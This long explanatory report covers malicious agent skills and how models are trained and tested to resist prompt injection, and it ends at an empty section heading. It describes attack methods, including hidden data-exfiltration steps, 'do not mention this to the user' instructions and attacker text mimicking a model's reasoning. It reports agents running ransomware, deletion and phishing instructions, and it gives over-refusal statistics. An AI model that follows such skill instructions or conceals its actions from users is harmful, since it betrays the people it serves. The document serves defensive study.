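# Can AI agents detect and refuse malicious instructions in skills when the skills are installed?

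## What is an agent skill, and what does the model read when one is installed?

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents, that an AI agent uses to do a particular job, such as filling in PDF forms or reviewing code. The agent consists of a language model and an agent program that lets the model open files, run commands and reach the internet. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first released skills on 16 October 2025, according to the software company Red Hat. Anthropic made the format an open standard that December, as it notes in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cursor load skills in much the same way, according to *Scan Before You Install* (2026), and so does OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people connect to their email, calendars and chat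 accounts.

Anyone can write a skill and put it online, so a user who installs one is often letting a stranger instruct the agent. Some skills are malicious, meaning they are built to harm the person who installs them, for instance by stealing passwords. The model reads almost none of a skill at installation, which makes it hard for the model to recognise and refuse a malicious one at that point.

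### What the folder contains

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard, requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that holds a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary prose, with no restriction on format. An author may add folders for scripts, further documentation, and templates or images. An experimental header field, allowed-tools, lists tools that the agent may use without asking first. Anthropic warns Claude Code users to review a project's skills before trusting the project, because a skill's author can use this field to give the skill broad access.

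Most skills contain no code. For *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. A script came with 44.1% of the skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, and with 11.8% to 15.7% of those from each of the other sources.

An attacker can therefore use either a skill's code or its written instructions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) calls these the code channel and the instruction channel. Its example of the instruction channel is a skill for summarising data files whose last step sends the user's file to an outside server, supposedly for validation. The skill needs no program of its own to do this, so a conventional malware scanner has no code to inspect.

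### One skill from download to update

A hypothetical, harmless skill called expense-sheet turns a folder of receipts into a spreadsheet. It contains a SKILL.md file, a reference file listing expense categories, and a small script that adds up the totals.

A user finds a skill on a public marketplace and downloads it. This is the risky route. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes public marketplaces as flooded with fake skills, whereas channels that control who may approve a skill can plausibly keep them out. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes installation as just a copy, in which the user places the skill's folder where the agent program looks for skills. The model has no part in this. From then on, the skill operates inside the agent's existing session, with whatever files, network access and credentials the agent already has.

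Next the agent program registers the skill. When a session starts, it puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's messages. For expense-sheet, this takes roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), going by Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation. Claude Code also watches its skill folders, so it can register a skill added mid-session without a restart. Everything else in each skill's folder stays on the disk. This design lets a user install many skills, because each adds only a few lines to what the model reads until a task needs it.

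Days later, the user asks for a spreadsheet of March's receipts. The model matches the request to the skill's description and opens SKILL.md. This step, called activation, brings the full instructions into the model's context for the first time. The context is the text the model works from when it decides what to do. The specification recommends keeping the instructions under 5,000 tokens, so the model may go from 100 tokens of the skill to about 5,000 in the middle of the user's task. In Claude Code, the instructions then stay in the conversation for the rest of the session. Claude Code can also run commands embedded in SKILL.md before the model receives the text. The list of expense categories enters the context only if the model follows a pointer to it.

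The agent program runs the script and returns only its output to the model, here a few totals, so the code itself never enters the context. This is fine for a harmless script that adds up numbers. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a malicious script can tamper with files or contact a server, and that the agent has no way to observe this before acting on the result. The user may not notice either. Permission settings determine whether a command needs approval, and *Scan Before You Install* explains that if the user has set an "always allow" rule for that kind of command, it runs without another prompt.

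When a skill's author publishes a new version, the user or an automatic updater replaces the old folder. Claude Code picks up a changed SKILL.md during a running session, but instructions already in the conversation stay the same until the skill is next activated. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the authority a user grants at installation persists across sessions, even if the skill's content later changes. Red Hat recommends reviewing every new version, since an upgrade can add malicious code to a skill that was safe when it was installed.

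### Who reads the skill at installation

Until a task calls for the skill, the model has only its name and description to judge by. An attacker can put malicious instructions in the description. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, 2025) found that a planted instruction worked on Claude Code equally well from the description and from the body. But a careful attacker will write an innocuous description and put the instructions elsewhere in the skill. To catch them at installation, someone has to arrange for the rest of the skill to be read, and who can do so depends on how the skill is installed.

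If a user installs a skill by copying its folder by hand, the model may not be running. Anthropic advises users to install skills from trusted sources, and otherwise to read the bundled files first, paying particular attention to code dependencies and outside network connections. A user who thinks of it could ask the agent to review the folder before moving it into place. The model would then have the whole text available, including scripts.

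An agent can also install a skill itself, on request or, as Holzbauer and colleagues suggest, after finding one on its own. Even then, the agent can complete the installation having read only the download command's output, because the command saves the skill's files to disk without putting their text into the context.

There is very little published evidence on whether agents read a skill before installing it. The closest thing to a test is an observation that Trend Micro, a security company, made in early 2026 about malicious OpenClaw skills. The company had found 39 that tried to get the agent to install a fake tool as a supposed prerequisite. With Claude Opus 4.5 as its model, OpenClaw identified the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, a considerably older model, it either installed the tool silently or kept prompting the user to install it. Trend Micro gives no number of runs, and newer models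 have since replaced both. The agent also already had the skill's instructions in its context when it stopped or went ahead. The observation therefore shows that a capable model can refuse a malicious skill once it has the text, but not whether it would open the file unprompted before copying it into place.

In the third case, someone uploads the skill to a platform, such as a marketplace or a company's own chat service, and the operator can scan the files before anyone uses the skill. The scanner is usually a separate program or model that isn't also working on a user's task. Anthropic, for example, offers scanning to Enterprise customers for skills they upload in claude.ai and its Cowork product, but not for skills added through its API.

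### Why a skill is harder to judge than an email

Prompt injection is text from a third party that makes a model do something its user did not ask for. According to Red Hat, the model interprets as an instruction something that was only meant as data. In the usual example, a user asks an agent to summarise their inbox, one email contains an instruction to forward the others to a stranger, and the model forwards them. This is hard to prevent, but everyone can agree that the model should have treated the email only as material to summarise. Developers can train a model to distrust instructions that appear in such places.

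Schmotz and colleagues observe that every line of a skill is typically an instruction. A defence that works by spotting instructions inside data is therefore useless for skills. The user installed the skill so that the agent would follow it, and a step that uploads a file could be an attack or the reason the user wanted the skill.

A model that refused all instructions from skills could not use skills, so a blanket rule of distrust fails. The model has to judge each instruction by its effect and by what the user would plausibly want. It often has little information for this at installation, when there is no task yet. Human reviewers face a similar difficulty. Schmotz and colleagues note that skill files can be long and refer to other files, and that a harmful line can sit among relevant, sensible ones.

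### How many skills are malicious?

Published figures for the share of skills that are vulnerable or malicious range from well under 1% to nearly half, mostly because they count different things. Many skills have a weakness that puts the user at risk although nobody intended harm, such as a password left in the file or a step that fetches web pages an outsider could tamper with. A skill is malicious if its author intended harm.

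Automated scanners often flag skills that are probably not malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues report that in March 2026 the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The researchers then took 2,887 pairings of a flagged skill with the GitHub project around it and checked whether the skill made sense as part of that project. Only 15 pairings, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. This check could miss a malicious skill if an attacker built a convincing project around it, and it cannot assess skills that have no GitHub project. The 0.52% is also a share of flagged pairings, not of all skills. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that close to half of ClawHub's skills were malicious.

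Snyk (2026), a security company, scanned 3,984 skills in February 2026 and found at least one security flaw in 1,467 of them (36.8%). The report's headline mistakenly calls these 1,467 malicious payloads. Snyk's scanners, which combine fixed rules with language models, rated a flaw as critical in 534 skills, and its staff confirmed malicious content in 76. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a later write-up by Snyk researchers Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, covers the same 3,984 skills and should not count as a second survey. It keeps the count of 76 malicious skills but corrects another figure. The first report said 10.9% of ClawHub skills had passwords or other secrets written into them, while the later one found them in 34 skills, under 1%.

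Two other audits searched specifically for malicious skills. For Koi's *ClawHavoc: 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, an OpenClaw agent and the security researcher Oren Yomtov audited every skill then on ClawHub, and Yomtov validated each finding. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit. It covers 98,380 skills collected in January 2026 from two community indexes, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Pattern matching, with GPT-5.2 analysing the instruction text, picked out 4,287 candidates. The team ran each one in an isolated container, with a 60-second limit and fake credentials as bait, and logged its behaviour. Of these, 762 showed some suspicious activity. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762, and a skill counted as malicious only if both judged it so.

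| Audit | Skills examined | Method | Malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 (all of ClawHub) | Audit by an agent, each finding validated by a researcher | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, update of 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 (ClawHub) | Continued scanning | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| Snyk, February 2026 | 3,984 (mainly ClawHub) | Automated scan, then human confirmation | 76 (1.9%) |
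| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 (two indexes of GitHub skills) | Pattern matching, trial runs, two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |

A large part of the spread comes from a few busy attackers. A single campaign accounted for 335 of Koi's 341 malicious skills. Without it, six remain out of 2,857, or about 0.2%, which is close to the academic figure. Liu and colleagues trace 54.1% of their 157 to one actor, who mass-produced imitations of known brands. Flooding a marketplace was easy. Snyk notes that in February 2026 an author needed only a SKILL.md and a week-old GitHub account to publish on ClawHub. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, cites a still higher figure from Bitdefender, which put the share at about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks. These percentages reflect who had been uploading that month more than how dangerous a typical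 skill is.

The low figure is a lower bound, because Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. When they rechecked a sample of 413 candidates that the trial runs had not confirmed, 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, and 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds. Nobody knows how many of those would have done harm. The population of skills has also grown since. Skills.sh listed 86,800 skills in March 2026, and by the time of their later write-up, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues put it at more than a million.

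Liu and colleagues labelled 632 separate problems in their malicious skills, of which 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in executable code. Most of the evidence is therefore in prose that a language model can read, which favours an extra reading at installation. But malicious skills are rare, so even an accurate check could raise more false alarms than real catches. At a rate of about one malicious skill in 630, a check that caught every malicious skill and wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless ones would raise about six false alarms for each real catch.

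## How are models trained to recognise and refuse malicious instructions?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests from users and, separately, to disregard instructions that a third party has planted in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A malicious skill fits neither case, because the user who installs it has asked for nothing harmful and wants the agent to follow the skill's instructions. Existing training protects against malicious skills only to the extent that these learned behaviours carry over.

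### Refusing harmful requests

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which gives it no particular tendency to refuse anything. Refusal training usually adds that tendency in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model requests paired with good answers, some of them refusals, and train it to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) note in *GPT-Red* that supervised fine-tuning needs a complete written answer for every example, whereas reinforcement learning works from malicious prompts and rewards safe behaviour.

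Their paper, from OpenAI, includes an exercise of this kind. An attacking model steers a conversation towards forbidden help, for example by turning a harmless question about debugging into a request for malware. A grader uses a written rubric to score how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacking model gets a higher reward the closer the reply comes to that answer, and the model under attack gets a higher reward for refusing or giving only safe help.

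A model could score perfectly on that exercise by refusing everything, so developers also test for over-refusal, or declining acceptable requests. Anthropic's test for Claude Code has 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware or software for spying on someone, and 61 that are sensitive but allowed, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic runs each request ten times, without the extra safeguards it may add in its products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released that September, reports that Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the others.

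Stricter refusal can make a model less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests and completed 91.6% of the permitted ones, while Opus 5 refused 89.0% and completed 99.8%. Small differences in these scores mean little, since Opus 5's refusal score fell to 83.6% in the September card after Anthropic updated the test.

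This training should help with a skill whose instructions are plainly malicious. A model that refuses to write ransomware for its user has learned something about what ransomware does, and can use that when a skill tells it to encrypt the user's files. But in these tests the user types the harmful request, which would usually harm somebody else. With a malicious skill, the user is the victim, and many of the instructions would seem ordinary if the user had given them.

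### Ranking instructions by their source

An agent's context mixes the user's request with text from strangers. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that prompt injection works because models often gave all of this text the same priority. They proposed a ranking and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow it. The developer's system message comes first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier outputs, and last tool outputs, such as web pages and search results.

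A model should sometimes follow a lower-ranked instruction. For example, if the system message tells the model to act as a car salesman and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the paper calls the request aligned because it serves the same goal. If the user instead tells the model to become a gardening helper, the instruction is misaligned.

The researchers created training data for aligned instructions by splitting up ordinary requests. A model might break a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into its parts, which the researchers would place at different ranks. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond as if the whole request had come from the highest rank. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. When ignoring that text left no way to proceed, the correct response was to refuse.

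The trained model did 63% better on a test of whether it could be tricked into revealing its system message. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal training, rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

Wallace and colleagues otherwise separated aligned from misaligned instructions, but they counted every instruction the model encountered while browsing or using tools as misaligned. That rule is sensible for search results, but it would make skills unusable, because skills work by giving the model instructions.

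Treating the skill as trusted has the opposite problem. The agent program already puts each skill's name and description in the system prompt, which has the highest rank. If the model also trusts the body of SKILL.md as much as it trusts its user, it will tend to follow the attacker's lines along with the rest. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that training teaches models to give more influence to text with a privileged tag, whatever the text contains. In ordinary prompt injection, some attackers forge such tags to make a tool's output look like a message from someone trusted. An attacker who writes a malicious skill may not need to forge a tag, because the user has already installed the skill for the model to follow.

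More recent work refines the ranking, but a ranking by source still cannot separate a good line from a bad one when both come from the same file. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions of different ranks, and raised its average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. They warn that models can learn over-refusal as a shortcut. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and sets the penalty for a violation by the rank of the rule that the model breaks, not by the damage the action would do to the user.

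### Preference training against injections

Companies keep most of their training recipes private, but *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes one in full. It improves on *SecAlign* (2024), whose creators did not regard it as a standalone solution. Both methods give the model an input containing a planted instruction, along with two possible responses, and train it to prefer the response that ignores the planted instruction.

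In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a recipe for whatever dish the data names. The data reads "Omelette", followed by a planted question about the origins of yoga. The preferred response is an omelette recipe. The rejected response is an answer about yoga. The model writes both itself before training begins: it gets the recipe task without the plant to produce the first, and the yoga question alone to produce the second. Training then minimises the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for learning from such pairs:

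$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big), \qquad \text{where } r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the whole input: the request for a recipe, the word "Omelette" and the planted question.
- $y_w$ is the preferred response (the recipe), and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the answer about yoga).
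- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after input $x$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training changes.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before training.
- $r(y)$ measures how far training has shifted the probability of response $y$. It is positive if $y$ has become more probable and negative if $y$ has become less so.
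- $\beta$ is a positive constant. A larger value holds the model closer to the frozen copy.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so $r$ is 0 for both responses and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. As an invented example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the recipe twice as probable as it was at the start and the yoga answer a tenth as probable. Then $r(y_w)$ is about 0.69 and $r(y_l)$ is about $-2.30$. The input to $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (0.69 + 2.30)$, or about 0.30, and the loss falls to about 0.55. Each training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so the model increasingly favours the recipe over the yoga answer. From thousands of such pairs on different subjects, the model should learn to disregard instructions in the part of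 the input marked as data.

This training can also teach a model to ignore legitimate instructions. The original SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore the last instruction they saw. In agent tasks, that was sometimes the user's own request, and the model returned nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data. With that change, their version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B completed 84.5% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, up from 15.5%.

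The finished model also resisted most planted instructions. The share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, another agent benchmark. The defence was much weaker against an attacker who could use the model's weights to search for effective wording. On a test of ordinary instruction-following, that attack still worked 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1%.

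The simulated injections, including the yoga question, are all harmless. The model learns to ignore them because of where they appear, and learns nothing about which actions do damage. Chen and colleagues say their method cannot protect an agent that has to decide for itself which parts of the input to follow, as an agent using a skill does. If a skill said to give a recipe and then explain the origins of yoga, the user might well want both.

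Chen and colleagues asked models to rewrite sentences that contained commands without carrying the commands out. The original Llama model succeeded 19.8% of the time, and the trained model succeeded 78.9% of the time. This result is more useful than the others for checking skills at installation, because a model that reviews a skill also has to read instructions as evidence without obeying them.

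### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks can overfit, resisting the patterns it has seen but not new ones. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI addresses this by training another model to keep finding new attacks on Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. The attacking model drafts a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would react, including its private reasoning. The attacking model revises the draft several times before finalising it, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI then trains the agent on attacks that currently work against it.

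In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. In December 2025, OpenAI shipped an Atlas model trained against this class of attacks, but said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends the idea by training the attacker and a varied group of defending models at the same time. One round of training goes as follows:

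1. The training system picks a task, the files that go with it and a defending model.
2. It chooses where the attack may go, such as one email or one search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking a secret key.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, studies what happens and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and a rejected attack earns nothing.
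5. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for finishing what the user asked.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Early in training, the attacker wrote direct commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to write text that resembled the defender's own reasoning, which the defender then treated as its own. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, these later attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained with GPT-Red's attacks. In scenarios outside its training, the attacker beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers.

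Wallace and colleagues left some kinds of attack and task out of GPT-5.6's training to test whether its resistance to malicious instructions would generalise. One omitted task was agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands much as it does when it uses a skill. Across the omitted attacks, datasets and areas, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. The training therefore does generalise, but the model still fails to resist many attacks that were chosen to be hard.

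The limit on what the attacker, GPT-Red, could change matters more for skills, because it gave the defenders no practice at distrusting files they are supposed to follow. GPT-Red could change a tool's response or ordinary files such as a downloaded market report, but never privileged files such as AGENTS.md, where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. This is realistic for most prompt injection, since a stranger can email someone but cannot normally edit their settings. However, a malicious SKILL.md is much more like AGENTS.md than like a market report, because the agent is supposed to follow it, but a stranger wrote all of it.

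Anthropic gives less detail about its methods. In the September 2026 system card, it says that after pretraining it trained the model to behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution, a published document describing the character it wants its models to have. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 work as an example of reinforcement learning that rewards models for resisting malicious inputs. In many of its products, Anthropic also runs probes that inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Some products also use a separate classifier that can block a dangerous action before the model carries it out.

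### Which signs of malice can a model use in a skill?

Most of this training rewards a model for ignoring a malicious instruction and continuing the task. This could cause harm when the task is to install a skill, because a model that ignores a malicious line and completes the installation has installed a malicious skill. The safe response is to stop and tell the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), however, lists both ignoring attacks and flagging them to the user as aims of the company's training.

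To know when to stop, the model has to judge what the instructions would do. The most obvious sign of malicious instructions is that they would cause severe harm. GPT-Red's goals included leaking private data, running untrusted code and deleting whole directories, and a skill can include instructions to do any of these. Refusal training and injection training both give a model practice at recognising such acts. But many legitimate skills also delete files or run downloaded code, so severity is enough to identify malicious instructions only in extreme cases.

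A step can also look wrong because it does not fit the skill's purpose. For judging such steps, the 2024 distinction between aligned and misaligned instructions is more useful than the ranking itself. In one training example from Wallace and colleagues, a chatbot that suggests hobbies should refuse a message telling it to insist that users first buy expensive equipment from a particular shop. In another, a budgeting chatbot should accept an instruction to remind the user to check their bank statements. Neither message looks dangerous, but only the second fits the chatbot's job.

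A model could compare each line of a skill with the skill's description in the same way. In expense-sheet, the hypothetical skill that turns receipts into a spreadsheet, a line that reads a folder of receipts would fit the description, but one that reads the browser's saved passwords would not. This comparison can fail because the attacker also writes the description. If the attacker writes that the skill will "back up your receipts online", a step that uploads them will seem to fit.

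An instruction to keep something from the user is more suspicious, since a legitimate skill rarely needs one. Liu and colleagues named their audit of malicious skills *Do Not Mention This to the User*. Any model that reads the file can see such an instruction, and it can be a warning even when the action it hides looks routine. It isn't proof of malice, because a skill's author might reasonably tell the agent not to narrate every step. Attackers can also often leave it out, because a script can send data away and return only a total, so that the agent sees nothing it could report.

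The last sign is an instruction to send data somewhere that neither the user nor the skill's purpose explains. With the data-summarising skill described earlier, a model can notice that summarising a file doesn't require uploading it to an outside server. But it usually can't tell from the text who runs the server, and the same instruction could be theft or a company's approved backup procedure.

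These signs are stronger in combination. A skill that uploads a file may be legitimate, but one that uploads a file unrelated to its purpose to an unexplained address, and tells the agent not to mention it, almost certainly isn't. However, the model needs the skill's full text to consider these signs together, and an ordinary installation does not provide it.

### How much has training reduced ordinary prompt injection?

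One large public test was a three-week competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack generally counted as a success only if it made the agent take a harmful action and left no trace in the agent's final message to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

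An attacker who keeps trying can succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred.

Newer models do better. Gray Swan and its partners built a fresh benchmark in early 2026 with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic published these results in July 2026:

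| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With only one attempt, the figures were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards are unlikely to explain Claude's lead, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and tested the others through their public services, which may have had some. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 was its most robust model yet on this benchmark. In that test, a classifier could pass blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8.

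OpenAI's own results differ. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the dataset from the 2025 competition, after one apparent success proved to be a grading error. For newer attacks in OpenAI's tests of agents, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. A perfect score on older attacks is evidently a poor guide to how well a model resists newer ones. The ranking of the models also depends on the test, since Luna did best in this one and worst in Anthropic's table.

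Attackers who adapt to their target are a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. For coding tasks, Anthropic used an automated attacker that had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, and allowed it 200 attempts per scenario. With extended thinking on, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded against Opus 5, down from 7.03% against Opus 4.8, but at least one attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real life, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every try. Someone writing a malicious skill faces fewer of these obstacles, because they can install popular agent programs on their own computer, rewrite the skill until it works, and publish only the final version.

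These figures measure how well models resist attacks from outside sources, not how often they refuse malicious skills. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers control a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email, a code comment or a configuration file, and kept the user's real request separate. For its tests, Anthropic likewise defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's results. A model can do well on such tests by following only the user's request and distrusting everything else. The harmful actions in Dziemian and colleagues' competition were also always clearly against the user's wishes, so it did not measure how models handle an instruction that is proper in one setting and harmful in another. To test whether a model refuses a malicious skill, researchers have to put the attack inside a skill that the user has chosen to install, as the benchmark Skill-Inject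 does.

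## How often do agents refuse plainly malicious instructions in a skill?

In the most direct published test, agents carried out between 8.5% and 68.3% of plainly malicious instructions in a single run, depending on the model. A plainly malicious instruction is one that no legitimate setting would justify, such as encrypting the user's files for ransom. Most of the models tested were from late 2025. Results for newer models are scattered and mixed, and in one case a newer Claude model ran a malicious skill that its predecessor had refused.

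### How Skill-Inject tests an agent

In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 plainly malicious instructions and 41 context-dependent ones, which would be proper in some settings. They inserted these into 23 ordinary skills for work such as editing documents, training models and taking payments. They then paired the altered skills with ordinary user tasks to make 202 test cases, 76 of which included a plainly malicious instruction.

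These 76 pairs include instructions to delete the whole file system, encrypt files for ransom, run a program downloaded from a stranger, and send phishing emails to everyone in the address book. Schmotz and colleagues call such injections obvious because an agent should never carry them out, but they aren't always easy to recognize. The planted text may appear in a list of sensible advice and describe the step as a safety measure or a routine check, so the agent has to work out what the step would do.

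For each test, the researchers put the altered skill and the files for one task in an isolated container. The agent receives an ordinary request, such as editing a presentation, and decides whether to open the skill. When it stops, the researchers save its files and a record of the commands it ran. A separate language model reads the agent's final message, searches the record for commands that belong to the attack, and judges whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's instruction. An attack counts as successful if there is evidence that it ran, whatever the agent told the user.

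The Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex and the Gemini models in Gemini CLI, so each result describes a model together with its agent program, and that combination matters a good deal. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Gemini CLI and Qwen Code on malicious skill files written by six models. Gemini CLI was much easier to exploit, and which agent was used mattered more than which model wrote the skill.

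### How often the agents carried out the attack

The table gives the share of plainly malicious instructions that each agent carried out in Skill-Inject. For the middle column, the researchers put each instruction at five different places in the same file and counted it as carried out if the agent followed it at least once. For the last column, they also varied the skill and the user's task.

| Model | One run | At least once in five positions | At least once in several varied runs |
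| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% | 19.4% |

Models from the same company differed widely in how many of these instructions they carried out. Sonnet 4.5 carried out nearly three times as many as Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, carried out more than twice as many as GPT-5.2.

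Opus 4.5 also did much worse in Skill-Inject than against ordinary prompt injection. Attacks on it succeeded 15.9% of the time in Skill-Inject, compared with 0.5% in the Gray Swan competition. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the competition's total includes many failed experiments and its successes generally exclude attacks that the agent's final message revealed. Still, one would expect a gap this large if a model had been trained to resist instructions in outside material but had little training in resisting malicious instructions in skills.

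The attacks in Skill-Inject are also fairly crude. Schmotz and colleagues write that a real attacker who tailored an instruction to one task and one model might succeed much more often, and there is some evidence for this. *SkillSecurer* (2026) describes a later attack method, POISE, that succeeded 89% of the time against GPT-5.2 in Codex. That test used a 25-task subset of Skill-Inject and only three kinds of attack. By comparison, GPT-5.2 carried out 18.3% of the plainly malicious instructions in the table above.

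The paper's text and tables are inconsistent in several places, so some of its numbers differ from those given here. It refers to 70 attack scenarios in one place and 71 instructions in another, and its breakdown by category adds up to 76. It describes the single-run column as covering 82 plainly malicious injections, but the benchmark has only 30, in 76 pairs. The 82 are presumably pairs from a slightly different version of the benchmark.

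The text and the table differ most on context-dependent instructions, where attack success ranges from 41.0% to 79.0% in the text and from 8.6% to 67.6% in the table. The table is probably right, because its figure for Sonnet 4.5 is closer to another paper's result. The text gives 52% for that model and the table gives 32.4%. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) ran 139 pairs from Skill-Inject on the same model and found an attack success rate of 36.0%.

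### Instructions hidden in scripts

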